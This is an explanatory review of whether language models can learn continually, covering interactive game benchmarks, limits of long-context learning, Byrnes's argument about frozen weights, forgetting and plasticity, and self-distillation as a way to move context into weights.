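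Han and colleagues' experiments help to separate the effects of poor presentation and poor memory, which had both hidden how well GPT-5.6 Sol could learn. The original harness gave models each screen as thousands of colour numbers in text. Replacing the numbers with a picture raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 47.3%. Longer limits on play and a continuous conversation then raised it to 65.8%, notes to 70.1%, and the ability to re-examine old frames to 94.1%. With the complete harness, however, the model did about as well from numbers as from pictures.

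DiG-bench consists of 70 new text games that Battleday and colleagues designed to have hard-to-discover rules. In one, lilies grow only on the graves of roses. In another, the player has to cross a barrier that is too wide for the only available bridge. Many games include a sandbox for experiments. In the bridge game's sandbox, the player can discover that standing on a certain symbol makes the bridge three times as long. Unlike ARC-AGI-3, the test doesn't penalise extra steps, because good experiments often take a player away from the goal.

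Each game was beaten by at least one person on the first try, while the best model, Claude Opus 5, beat 50 games. Gemini 3.1 Pro beat 18, but it beat 69 when the researchers told it the rules. It could evidently read the games and plan well enough to win, so its difficulty was working out the rules. On levels that both Gemini and people completed, Gemini took 46 steps on average and people took 49. But this comparison leaves out the many levels that Gemini never completed, where the human advantage was greatest.

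Better vision therefore can't explain the whole difference between people and the models of mid-2026. The human standard is generous, though, because a game counts as solved if a single player beat it, and the organisers recruited partly from puzzle-solving communities. Models also improved quickly. In Zeng and colleagues' tests on the 21 public DiG-bench games, GPT-6 Astra won 19 at its highest effort with the basic harness and all 21 with Schema.

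### What the models had practised

Battleday and colleagues suspect that the latest models do well because developers now train them in a vast range of practice environments, so a new short game falls between games they have already practised. If so, this is meta-learning as AdA's designers intended it, on a much larger scale. Training the same model with and without those environments and comparing how fast each version learns new games would confirm their explanation, but no company has published such an experiment.

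*ARC-AGI-3*, from the ARC Prize Foundation, warns that a high score is less impressive if a company has trained its model on imitations of the test. A company can generate millions of similar puzzles and train on the successful solutions, which leaves the model little to work out during the test. There is some evidence that models had absorbed the foundation's earlier puzzles. Gemini 3 used their standard colour code in its reasoning, although the prompt had not mentioned it. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation deliberately made the private games different from the public ones, but a company could still build a wide variety of small grid games and train on those.

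The scores are consistent with some kind of specialised practice. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1, the foundation's first set of puzzles, which are not interactive, but only 2.55% on the interactive ARC-AGI-3. A model can evidently be good at spotting patterns without being good at exploring. The leading models may do better on ARC-AGI-3 because they have practised exploration more, or because they are larger or have better memory features.

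Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track of the foundation's 2026 competition with 72.56%, according to Faisal. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry, which ran a compressed open model on a single graphics card for nine hours and scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. It tested its guesses with short runs of actions and kept files of confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful scripts, but it did not change its weights in response to the test games. After six hours, one version switched to weights that had been trained further with reinforcement learning. Frieder credits the result to many design choices together, so it is unclear how much the extra training contributed.

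Even if developers did practise on similar games, people had a similar advantage, since most adults have played video games for years. Practice can count as learning to learn if it helps with games whose rules are new, as they were in the private games. How far that help extends is less certain. The foundation acknowledges that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. People also finish most of them in minutes, whereas MazeBench, which Zeng and colleagues also used, lasts much longer. GPT-6 Astra with Schema explored the MazeBench maze for tens of thousands of moves, reusing what it had learned along the way, and collected as many gems as the median of the 50 best human players.

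## Whether context can stand in for changes to the weights

People can master a short puzzle game in minutes, but they need months to become good at a job. Optimists answer that a context window may one day hold months of experience, so a model could learn the job without any change to its weights.

### Six months in one window

Dario Amodei gave a cautious version of this view in a February 2026 interview with Patel. He likened in-context learning to human learning on the job, "but a little weaker and a little short term". A person would need days or weeks to read a million words, so a context window of a million tokens can hold days of human learning. He thought this ability, added to what a model learns in training, might be enough for a "country of geniuses in a data center", his phrase for AI systems as capable as Nobel Prize winners. Anthropic was also working on models that keep what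 they learn.

His main example was programming, where a new engineer might take six months to understand a large codebase, while a model can read the code into its context and start work. Patel replied that a codebase is an unusually complete record of what the job requires, and that he didn't know how many other jobs have such a record.

Six months of work is far more than current context windows can hold. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours gets through 120,000 words, or about 160,000 tokens. Over 125 working days, that comes to about 20 million tokens, at least ten times what models could hold in early 2026. If the model also has to watch a screen, the same 1,000 hours take up a billion tokens, at Patel's figure of a million tokens per hour of video. Amodei regards longer windows as an engineering problem that requires developers to train on longer inputs and find enough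 memory to run the model.

### How well models use long contexts

A model may accept a million tokens and still use them poorly. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on inputs of 8,000 to one million tokens. On average, a model's mean score over all lengths up to a million tokens was 24% lower than its mean score over lengths up to 128,000. Claude Opus 4.6's score fell by only 8.5%, while the largest drop was 60.5%. Some of the drop occurred because the testers had to cut the middle out of inputs that were too long for a model's context window.

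The loss also depended on the task. GPT-5.2's score for finding particular passages fell from 88 to 47, but its score for learning to sort items from labelled examples was still 98. This supports the optimists, since sorting from examples is closer to learning than finding passages is. But it is a very simple kind of learning, and models show more weakness on harder tasks. *CorpusQA* (2026), which tests models with questions about whole collections of documents, reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 80 at 128,000 tokens to 51 at a million. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) found that models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 often did well on basic tasks with long inputs, but their scores collapsed as the tasks became harder.

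Handling a longer context may be easier than combining the information in it. *MSA* (2026) describes a model that selects the relevant parts of a very large memory instead of attending to all of it. Its score for answering questions fell by only 8.8% as the memory grew from 16,000 to 100 million tokens, which is five times as much as the six months of reading. But a model can answer such questions by finding the right passage, while a new employee has to combine what thousands of passages imply.

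A better test of learning is whether a model can use ideas that weren't in its training data. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 500 expert-written contexts containing new knowledge, such as the laws of a fictional country or the syntax of an invented programming language. The contexts averaged only about 10,000 tokens. Ten leading models solved 17.2% of the tasks on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. Without the contexts, a model solved fewer than 1%, so the models' successes did come from learning. The models did worst, at 11.8%, when they had to infer a law from data or reason about a simulated environment.

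These tasks are graded strictly, on about 17 criteria each, so an answer can use most of the new material correctly and still fail. The necessary information was nearly always present, though. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) traced 95.5% of the requirements it examined to the task or its context. It also tested twelve methods of helping models use the material, and they did little better than putting the whole text in the prompt. None of these tests includes the models of autumn 2026, which learned unfamiliar games far better than their predecessors, so current scores may be much higher.

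### Storage per token

Long contexts take a lot of memory and computation because of how models store them. Nearly all language models are transformers, networks in which every token passes through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes and stores two lists of numbers for the token, a key and a value. When it processes a later token, it compares another list computed for that token, the query, with the stored keys and draws most on the values whose keys match best. This operation is called attention, and the stored lists are called the key-value cache.

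Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, and each key or value consists of 1,024 numbers of 16 bits. The cache therefore grows by $80 \times 2 \times 1{,}024 \times 16 \approx 2.6$ million bits, or 320 kilobytes, per token. In training, the model had $70 \times 10^9$ weights of 16 bits in which to store what it learned from $15 \times 10^{12}$ tokens. Patel's ratio in the June essay for Dwarkesh Podcast follows:

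$$\frac{2{,}621{,}440}{(70\times 10^{9}\times 16)\,/\,(15\times 10^{12})}\approx\frac{2{,}621{,}440}{0.075}\approx 35\ \text{million}$$

At this rate, six months of reading would take up about 6.5 terabytes, more than 45 times the size of the weights. Newer designs need less memory per token, and Patel doesn't think architecture is the main obstacle.

At 0.075 bits per token, the weights can't hold a transcript, because even a well-trained model needs about 3 bits to specify the next token of ordinary text. They have to keep what recurs across many documents, such as grammar or the rules of arithmetic. The cache doesn't have to compress text this way. Patel compares it to the memory of rare people who can recall tables of random numbers years later but struggle with abstractions and metaphors.

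Llama 3's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so each token in its context conveys at most 17 bits. The other 2.6 million bits stored for that token are intermediate results, which the model could recompute from the text and its weights. The ratio therefore doesn't prove that a model learns 35 million times as much from a token in its context. It also doesn't show that detailed memory gets in the way of generalising, because a model with a large cache still uses its compressed weights to interpret everything in the cache. The calculation shows that keeping experience in context takes a lot of memory, but it doesn't show whether a model can build new understanding there.

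### Copying a learner

Byrnes argued in 2026 that context can't stand in for changes to the weights, or not very far. He began by imagining a transformer that imitates another network while that network is still learning. The learner is DeepMind's deep Q network of 2013, which starts with random weights and learns Atari games by playing them. The transformer trains to predict the learner's next move at each of a million steps, as the learner gets better at the game Breakout. The transformer's developers then freeze its weights and let it play.

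The frozen imitator may play about as well as the learner did at some moment it observed. But if the learner continues for another ten million moves, it will find strategies that the imitator has never seen, and Byrnes expects the imitator not to find them. To keep up, the imitator would have to work out how millions of further updates would change the learner's weights, using only its own activations, the temporary numbers it computes while processing each token.

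In theory, a perfect imitator could imitate a learner whose weights change. Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that considers every possible computer program, would eventually settle on the learner's own program, including the rule for updating its weights, but it would need unlimited computing power. Training a transformer searches only among the things that a transformer with fixed weights can compute. Byrnes thinks it practically impossible that these include running a different large learning program for millions of steps. The only realistic way to find out where so much learning leads is to actually update the weights, and a system that does this is no longer just imitating.

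The same applies to imitating people. According to Byrnes, a language model can imitate a person as they are today, or as they would be after a month of introductory category theory. But he says it can't imitate the process of change well enough to continue it for years, into a subject nobody has written about.

### A century in a sealed data centre

Byrnes turned Amodei's phrase into a thought experiment about a country of human geniuses sealed in a data centre for 100 years, with a virtual world to live in. By the end, they would have developed new sciences and schools of philosophy. Byrnes asks whether language models with fixed weights and very long contexts could do the same. He allows that the models might match the people over one minute, because people learn little in a minute.

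To explain his doubt about the longer period, Byrnes proposes a smaller experiment, which nobody has carried out. Developers would train a model on text from which they had removed linear algebra and everything that depends on it, then put linear algebra textbooks in its context. Byrnes predicts that the model couldn't solve hard problems that go beyond the books. Concepts in linear algebra build on one another. Eigenvectors make no sense without matrix multiplication, which makes no sense without matrices. While a transformer processes one token, each layer can use only what lower layers have already worked out. The model would have to work through the whole sequence of concepts within those layers, then do it again for the next token.

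One critic replied that the model can write. Each token it writes is fed back into the first layer, so a conclusion from the top layer can become a starting point for the next step. A model could work out what a matrix is, write an explanation suited to itself, and then build on that explanation. Byrnes answered that such notes only make the textbook longer. If the model can't learn eigenvectors from any textbook in one pass through its layers, it can't learn them from a textbook with its own notes at the end. Similarly, the number theory student couldn't have understood her later notes when she started, because her brain changed as she learned and the notes record only some of the results.

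Byrnes overstates how completely the model starts again, because the cache keeps the results of processing earlier tokens and later tokens can use them. But the early layers of a new token can use only the early-layer results of the old ones, so depth is still limited. The dispute is therefore about whether a model can write explanations simple enough for it to absorb within a few layers. *CL-bench* comes closest to testing this, because some of its contexts define new mathematical systems. The models' low scores suggest that this kind of learning is hard for them, but their successes show that it is possible, at least for subjects much shallower than linear algebra.

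The models in the sealed data centre could also use its computers to train new versions of themselves on their discoveries, as people would teach theirs to students. Byrnes doubts that this would produce useful new concepts, but he treats it as a separate question because his argument is about models whose weights stay fixed.

### Algorithm distillation

A DeepMind experiment appears to contradict the claim about imitating a learner. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, trained ordinary reinforcement learning programs on many small tasks and saved everything each program did, from its first clumsy attempts to its best. They then trained a transformer to predict the actions in these histories by minimising

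$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{n}\sum_{t}\log P_\theta\big(a_t^{(n)} \mid h_{t-1}^{(n)},\, o_t^{(n)}\big)$$

Here $a_t^{(n)}$ is the action the learner took at time $t$ on task $n$, $o_t^{(n)}$ is what it observed, and $h_{t-1}^{(n)}$ is its earlier history, spanning several episodes (separate tries at the task). Since the learner improves from one episode to the next, the transformer can predict the learner's actions well only if it also predicts the improvement.

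In one task, Dark Room, an agent has to find an invisible goal in a nine-by-nine grid. With its weights frozen, the transformer got better at finding new goals from one episode to the next, and it improved in fewer episodes than the programs it had imitated. A transformer trained only on expert play mostly failed to improve, so training on histories of learning made a difference. The context had to cover two to four episodes for nearly perfect results.

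*Caution when interpreting DeepMind's in-context RL paper* points out that Dark Room's 81 tasks differ only in where the goal is, so an agent that has reached the goal once knows everything it needs. An agent would therefore show the same improvement if it followed a simple rule of returning to where an earlier episode in the context succeeded, and wandering if none had. The context window held only a few episodes, so even after hundreds of them the transformer could use only the most recent ones.

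Another of the experiments gives stronger evidence. In it, the transformer had to find the paying arms of a ten-armed slot machine. The odd-numbered arms were usually better in training, and the even-numbered ones were usually better in the test. The transformer still did nearly as well as the standard search method it had imitated, so it had learned to search and not just to prefer certain arms. But here, too, it learned only one short method for one narrow kind of task.

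None of the experiments required the transformer to go beyond its teachers, because Laskin and colleagues let each teacher practise until it had mastered its task. Learning faster than the teacher is different, and Byrnes compares it to watching a friend take 20 tries to find a video game boss's weak point, then beating the boss in two. He proposes cutting the histories off before the teacher has finished learning, to see whether the imitator keeps improving past anything it has seen. Laskin and colleagues' results show that a transformer can imitate a little learning, which Byrnes accepts, but they don't address his claim about millions of steps.

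### Gradient descent inside attention

Other researchers have found something like weight updates inside the network. The usual training method is gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the error. von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed that attention can do the same arithmetic. Suppose the context contains $N$ examples, each pairing an input $x_i$ with an output $y_i$, and the model has to predict the output for a new input $x$. A simple learner would predict $Wx$, starting from $W = 0$. One step of gradient descent on the squared error, with step size $\eta$, gives the prediction

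$$\Delta W\,x = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\,(x_i^{\top}x)$$

This is also a formula for a simplified kind of attention, with $x$ as the query, the $x_i$ as keys and the $y_i$ as values. The network compares the new input with each example's input and adds up the examples' outputs, weighting each by how well its input matches.

For instance, if the context shows that 1 goes with 2 and 2 goes with 4, the rule is to double. With $\eta = 0.2$, one step gives $W = 1$, so the prediction for 3 is 3. A second step gives $W = 1.5$ and a prediction of 4.5, and a third gives 5.25, approaching 6. Each layer of attention can carry out one step. When von Oswald and colleagues trained small networks on problems like this, the networks learned nearly the same solution by themselves, and deeper ones found improvements on plain gradient descent.

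The result proves that a network with frozen weights can contain a learning procedure. But if each step takes a layer, a model with 80 layers can perform only about 80 steps per token, while AlphaZero's training took 700,000. Byrnes himself cites the paper as evidence that in-context learning can imitate a small number of updates.

Real language models may not learn in context by gradient descent at all. Von Oswald and colleagues expected their simplified networks to explain only part of in-context learning. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023) found that full-scale models given examples in context behave differently from models trained on the same examples. For instance, they respond differently to changes in the examples' order. *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (2023) found that untrained transformers scored as well as trained ones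 on the measures that had suggested a similarity between in-context learning and gradient descent.

A more general result applies to any text. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, compared what a transformer layer does with and without a context $C$. Let $A(x)$ be the output of attention for the token $x$ alone, $A(C,x)$ the output with the context, and $W$ the weights that act on it next. The context then has exactly the same effect as adding this matrix to $W$:

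$$\Delta W = \frac{W\,\big(A(C,x)-A(x)\big)\,A(x)^{\top}}{\lVert A(x)\rVert^{2}}$$

Multiplying $W + \Delta W$ by $A(x)$ gives $W A(C,x)$, as required. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extends the formula to later layers and more realistic networks.

Reading a context therefore has something in common with changing the weights. But $\Delta W$ is different for every token $x$, and the effect disappears when the context is removed. The formula also holds for a meaningless prompt and for a network with random weights, so it doesn't by itself show that a network has learned anything useful. Dherin and colleagues acknowledge that one can rewrite any series of changes as a form of gradient descent.

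### The Bayesian reply

Another reply to Byrnes rests on Bayesian inference, the standard rule for revising beliefs in the light of evidence. Some researchers conjecture that in-context learning approximates this rule, and that ordinary training does too. If both are right, learning in context should be able to reach the same conclusions as learning in the weights. Under the rule, the probability of a hypothesis $h$ after seeing data $D$ is

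$$P(h \mid D) \propto P(D \mid h)\,P(h)$$

A hypothesis with a prior probability of 1 in 1,000 that predicts each observation ten times better than its rivals reaches about even odds after three observations. But a hypothesis with a prior of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence. Byrnes objects that a whole new science lies far outside the hypotheses that a trained transformer can represent, so a longer context would only supply more evidence for choosing among the wrong ones. He takes no position on whether in-context learning is Bayesian.

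This restates the earlier disagreement. A model can combine familiar ideas into hypotheses that nobody has written down, so it can consider many more hypotheses than its training text contains. How far beyond that text it can go is an empirical question that the conjecture about Bayesian inference doesn't settle.

### After reinforcement learning

The imitation argument doesn't strictly apply to a model that has also had reinforcement learning, because such a model doesn't have to copy a learner. Its developers can reward any way of using the context that leads to success, and practice on varied tasks can teach it to explore, as it does with unfamiliar games. R1-Zero learned to go back over its own work without examples from DeepSeek.

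Byrnes believes that his conclusion still holds, because the weights are frozen whichever kind of training set them. He is right about what a model can compute for a single token, since reinforcement learning can't add layers. But it can improve the text a model writes as it works, including explanations to itself, and the argument about imitation doesn't show any limit to that improvement. That leaves Byrnes with a prediction that writing won't be enough to develop a long series of new concepts that build on one another.

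To reward a model directly for learning a job over six months, developers would need attempts of some 20 million tokens, about 300 times as long as R1-Zero's longest, and each attempt might yield a single score. They will more likely train on shorter sessions and hope that the skill carries over. Byrnes's critic conceded that current models are bad at building on new concepts and that reinforcement learning is an inefficient way to teach this skill, but still thought it plausible that more training would succeed. He also suspected that models could automate AI research without much of this ability, since that research relies on well-developed subjects that pretraining already covers.

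### Notes and external memory

When a task is too long for the context window, a model has to rely on notes. These can include working programs as well as facts and instructions, and the model can run those programs in a later session without understanding how it arrived at them.

In Patel's analogy, a beginner can't learn to play the saxophone from the previous student's notes on breath and fingering, because the skill consists of adjustments that the previous student could feel but not describe. The analogy is weaker for work that people do in writing. A model that reads notes about a codebase is already a skilled programmer, so it resembles an experienced saxophonist reading an unfamiliar score. Notes should therefore help more when a new job requires new information than when it requires a new skill.

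The experiments with unfamiliar games show that notes can also leave out information. GPT-6 Astra lost more than a third of its ARC-AGI-3 score when it could keep only its own notes, and GPT-5.6 Sol gained far more from access to old frames than from notes. A model often can't tell in advance which details will matter, and an exact record lets it look them up later. These games last hours at most, though, so the results don't show how well notes work over months of work.

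Patel's own experience suggests where they fall short. He said in the February interview that models did "a seven-out-of-ten job" of picking good clips from a transcript, but that he could not help them improve as he would an employee. His video editors spend months learning his taste and his audience's. Amodei expected a future model to learn the same things from old interviews, the edit history and viewers' comments, and by asking the staff questions. Those records show which passages an editor cut but seldom why. A model would have to work out the reasons itself, and do so again in the next session unless it could put them into words.

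## Updating the weights after deployment

Patel's video editors remember his taste from one day to the next because learning it changed their brains. A model could keep such lessons in the same way only if its developers kept adjusting its weights after release. In his June 2026 essay for Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel estimates that laboratories use 30 to 50% of their computing power to run models for users, and that this work does almost nothing to improve the models. He compares a model to a brilliant graduate student who is given more and more classroom case studies but never an internship.

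Continuing to train a model after deployment is risky because it may lose abilities it already has or lose the ability to learn.

### Forgetting and loss of plasticity

All of a network's abilities depend on the same set of weights. Each training step changes those weights to reduce the error on the current examples, without accounting for the effect on other abilities. The network can therefore lose what it learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Before release, developers limit this by mixing examples from many subjects in each batch, but a model that learns after deployment gets a single stream of related experience. In Training Data's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Javed says that updating a whole model on one example from such a stream badly damages what it already knew.

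Loss of plasticity shows up only when a network has to learn something new. Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and others measured it in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (*Nature*, 2024). They trained networks to distinguish two kinds of object in photographs, then another two, and so on through thousands of pairs. Each score covered only the current pair, so forgetting earlier pairs couldn't lower it. Accuracy still fell from 89% on an early pair to 77% on the 2,000th, about the level of a network with no hidden layers. The same loss occurred in reinforcement learning when a simulated four-legged robot had to walk on a floor whose friction kept changing.

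In the failing networks, a growing share of units gave the same output whatever the input, and the weights kept getting larger. A new network starts with random weights, so its units respond in varied ways that training can develop, and long training uses this variety up. The remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps putting a little of it back. The program keeps a running score of how useful each unit is:

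$$u_i \leftarrow \eta\,u_i + (1-\eta)\,|h_i|\sum_k |w_{ik}|$$

Here $h_i$ is the output of unit $i$, the $w_{ik}$ are the weights on its connections to the next layer, and $\eta$, a number slightly below 1, makes the score change slowly. A unit with weak output or weak connections scores low. From time to time, the program gives a tiny fraction of the lowest-scoring units new random incoming weights. It sets their outgoing weights to zero, so the replacement hardly disturbs the network, and it doesn't replace new units until they have had time to become useful. Networks trained this way kept learning through thousands of pairs.

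These networks were tiny compared with language models, which may lose plasticity much more slowly. Continual backpropagation also does little to protect old knowledge, so a model that learns for years would need a separate remedy for forgetting.

### Why practice overwrites less

Some kinds of training cause much less forgetting than others. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained dozens of copies of a 3-billion-weight Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools. They used GRPO for some copies and supervised fine-tuning for others. They left out GRPO's penalty for moving away from a reference model, so the training formula had no term to keep the model close to its starting point. They tested every copy on six benchmarks of unrelated abilities, such as general knowledge and coding.

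The copies trained by reinforcement learning improved at the new task with hardly any change in their older abilities. The fine-tuned copies reached similar accuracy on the new task only by losing older abilities. The loss was steepest in mathematics, where even small gains on the new task came with large drops in older abilities.

To find out why, Shenfeld and colleagues looked for a quantity that would predict forgetting under either method. The best was the distance between the old and new models' probabilities on the new task:

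$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathbb{D}_{KL}[\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)]\big]$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original model, $\pi$ the trained one and $x$ a question from the new task. In the language models, this distance accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting. It accounted for 96% in a small image network, which they could train to completion many times. Measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for only 34 to 58% there.

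The image network shows how practice keeps the distance small. Its task was to classify a handwritten digit as even or odd by outputting any digit of the same parity. Suppose that, for a picture of a 4, it initially gives 40% of its probability to "4", 10% to "8" and the rest to odd digits. Practice strengthens right answers in proportion to how often the network already gives them, so it ends up near 80% for "4" and 20% for "8". A fine-tuning set might instead label the picture "8", which would move nearly all the probability to that digit. Both networks now always answer correctly, but practice moved the network by $\log_2(1/0.5) = 1$ bit and fine-tuning moved it by $\log_2(1/0.1) \approx 3.3$ bits.

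Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, the policy gradient finds the successful policy closest to the starting one. Their proof measures distance from the new model to the old, the reverse of the formula above, but the reversed measure predicted forgetting almost as well in the image network.

GRPO differs from fine-tuning in two ways: it trains on the model's own answers, and it learns from wrong answers as well as right ones. The researchers also tested which difference mattered. On the chemistry questions, a method that trained only on the model's own correct answers did about as well as GRPO. A method that used right and wrong answers the model hadn't written caused about as much forgetting as ordinary fine-tuning, so the benefit came from training on the model's own answers.

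Imitation can be as safe as reinforcement learning if the examples are right. For the image network, the researchers worked out which labels would give perfect accuracy while changing it least, and fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Practice happens to generate examples of this kind.

Shenfeld and colleagues also found that rounding causes the extremely sparse updates that Patel and others attribute to reinforcement learning. In these updates, most weights don't change at all. Training programs often store weights as 16-bit numbers, and rounding to 16 bits erases very small changes. With 32-bit numbers, the models performed identically and the updates were no longer sparse. Sparse updates are therefore weak evidence that practice teaches a model little.

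### Later evidence on forgetting

Other studies have found the same advantage after a single round of training. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports that, in a 3-billion-weight model, reinforcement learning preserved more of the internal circuits behind earlier abilities than fine-tuning did, but taught the new task more slowly. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that, after further reinforcement learning, models kept almost all of their ability to follow instructions.

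Training a model in several rounds is harder than training it in one. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-weight model that reads images and text on five tasks in turn, including medical questions, navigation and financial charts. They chose recent datasets because a model can easily seem to remember a task if its pretraining data included similar material.

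| Method | Average accuracy just after each task | Average accuracy after all five |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.8% | 40.3% |
| GRPO | 59.3% | 48.5% |
| GSPO, a variant of GRPO | 70.1% | 55.9% |
| CPO, the researchers' own method | 69.7% | 67.3% |

Reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than imitation, but still caused a lot. General abilities also declined. The average score on a set of other benchmarks fell from 59.5% to 53.1% after training with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, and to 44.9% after fine-tuning by imitation.

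Luo and colleagues explain the loss by noting that a model can stay close to its old behaviour on the new task while drifting on earlier tasks, where its behaviour is no longer measured. Distance on the new task reliably indicates drift on earlier tasks only if the tasks are alike. Their method, CPO, marks the weights that moved most during each task and penalises moving them later. It needs no old data, which matters for a model that has learned from private work.

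A model can forget a skill even when the set of problems never changes. Under GRPO, it learns nothing more from a problem that it solves every time, so training on other problems can weaken the skill. If the success rate falls to almost zero, practice can no longer restore the skill.

Shen, Milani and colleagues isolated this effect in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) by saving the successful attempts from GRPO runs and fine-tuning fresh copies of the models on them. One copy was trained on the attempts in their original order and another on the same attempts shuffled. The original order caused more forgetting in all six comparisons. In the worst case, the original-order copy of a small Llama model learning to code finished 12.4 points below its best level on the average problem, compared with 4.3 points for the shuffled copy. With 64 attempts per problem, the original-order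 copy solved 71% of the problems and the shuffled copy solved 78%. This may partly explain why trained models can no longer solve some problems that their base models could.

Shen and colleagues reduced forgetting by mixing old successes into later training. This worked during reinforcement learning as well, and final accuracy was about the same or higher. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) found that replaying pretraining text also greatly reduces forgetting, and that text the model generates itself works just as well. But replay can't add capacity to a model, and the same paper reports that limited capacity sets a minimum amount of forgetting.

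Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) challenge *RL's Razor* most directly in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*. They trained small models to match the output probabilities of larger ones, on text written by either the small model or the large one. Which model wrote the text had little effect on forgetting, but the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, had a large effect. At the lower rate, average scores on unrelated tests changed by at most 1.3 points, while at five times that rate they fell by 11 to 14 points.

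This doesn't refute the original result, since Piskorz and colleagues compared two forms of distillation with each other, rather than practice with ordinary fine-tuning. Their teacher models also came from the same family as the students, so the teachers' text may have been fairly close to what the students would have written. The two studies agree that a model can learn from other people's text without much forgetting. Training on a model's own attempts seems to be one good way to keep changes small, and taking small steps is another.

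### From context to weights

Reinforcement learning needs a score, which most work doesn't provide. On-policy self-distillation can train a model without one. It works like the distillation that DeepSeek uses to combine its specialists, except that the model is its own teacher. Suppose developers want a model to learn a company's booking software and have a worked example for each kind of request. One copy of the model, the student, answers a request without seeing the example. A second copy, the teacher, sees the example and gives its own probabilities for each token of the student's answer.

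If the student gave 70% to the command "search" and 20% to "reserve", and the teacher gave them 10% and 85%, the update makes "search" less likely and "reserve" more likely. The loss, as Robert and Qader (2026), in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, set it out apart from a cap on extreme values, is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\mathbb{D}_{KL}\big[\pi_T(\cdot\mid x,c,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big]\right]$$

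where $x$ is the request, $c$ the extra information, $y$ the student's answer, $\pi_\theta$ the student and $\pi_T$ the teacher. Only the student's weights change during the update. Some versions keep the teacher fixed, while others let it slowly follow the student.

Nobody has to check the answer, because the lesson is the difference that $c$ makes to the model's own predictions. The extra information can be a worked example, an error message or the record of a whole working session. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, show that the method amounts to reinforcement learning with the reward

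$$r = \log \pi(y\mid x,c) - \log \pi(y\mid x)$$

An answer earns more if the extra information makes it look likelier than it did before.

Patel thinks this could train a model's experience on the job into its weights. The teacher would be the model at the end of a long session, with all of it still in context. He points out that fine-tuning on the transcript would be a poor substitute, because people don't get better at a job by memorising every word of every day.

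An experiment with new facts supports this. Shenfeld and colleagues used about 200,000 tokens of Wikipedia articles to teach a 7-billion-weight Qwen model about natural disasters of 2025, which happened after its training data ended. They asked it direct questions about the articles and indirect ones, such as which countries had needed humanitarian aid that year.

| Method | Direct questions, fully correct | Indirect questions |
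|---|---|---|
| No training, right article in context | 91% | 100% |
| Predicting the articles' text | 9% | 7% |
| Fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |

The self-distilled model nearly matched the model that could read the article, and it could use the facts to answer questions that no article answered directly. In another experiment, the researchers taught a model chemistry, tool use and medical reasoning one after the other. With self-distillation, the model kept each skill as it learned the next, while ordinary fine-tuning made earlier skills fade as soon as training on a new one began. Self-distillation took about four times as long as fine-tuning.

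### Where self-distillation fails

Self-distillation helps less when the teacher learns little from its context. In the chemistry experiment, a 3-billion-weight model did worse with self-distillation than with fine-tuning, while a 7-billion-weight model did four points better and a 14-billion-weight model did seven points better. Shenfeld and colleagues also struggled to get a model that answered immediately to reason first, because the change was too far from its usual behaviour. Some student models picked up unwanted habits, such as opening with "Based on the text" when there was no text.

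Those experiments used expert examples. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, got much worse results with SDPO, a version in which the teacher sees feedback on the attempt. They trained models on mathematics, science, tool use and coding, in that order. In the first stage, SDPO raised the AIME score from 33% to 56%, compared with 45% for GRPO. By the end of the last stage, the AIME score was back down to 34%, and the tool-use score had fallen to 10%, from 49% before any training. A version with a rapidly updated teacher collapsed completely in the third stage. GRPO learned more slowly but finished above the original model in every category.

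Wang and colleagues blame the detailed corrections that make the method fast. An error in the teacher's probabilities can affect thousands of tokens, and if the teacher is updated along with the student, the error carries over into the teacher and then back into the student's training. They got better results in mathematics by keeping the teacher fixed for ten steps at a time and then replacing it with a recent copy of the student.

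A subtler problem also appears in mathematics, where a teacher that has the solution in its context gives low probability to the student's expressions of uncertainty. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Thinking Collapse in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) traced a sharp decline in reasoning to points where the student could continue in several ways and the teacher suppressed these expressions. The student learned to sound as confident as the teacher without having the solution. The training suppressed the same habits of stopping and checking that R1-Zero had developed through practice. Blending in the original model's probabilities at the points where this happened raised average accuracy by up to 4.1 points.

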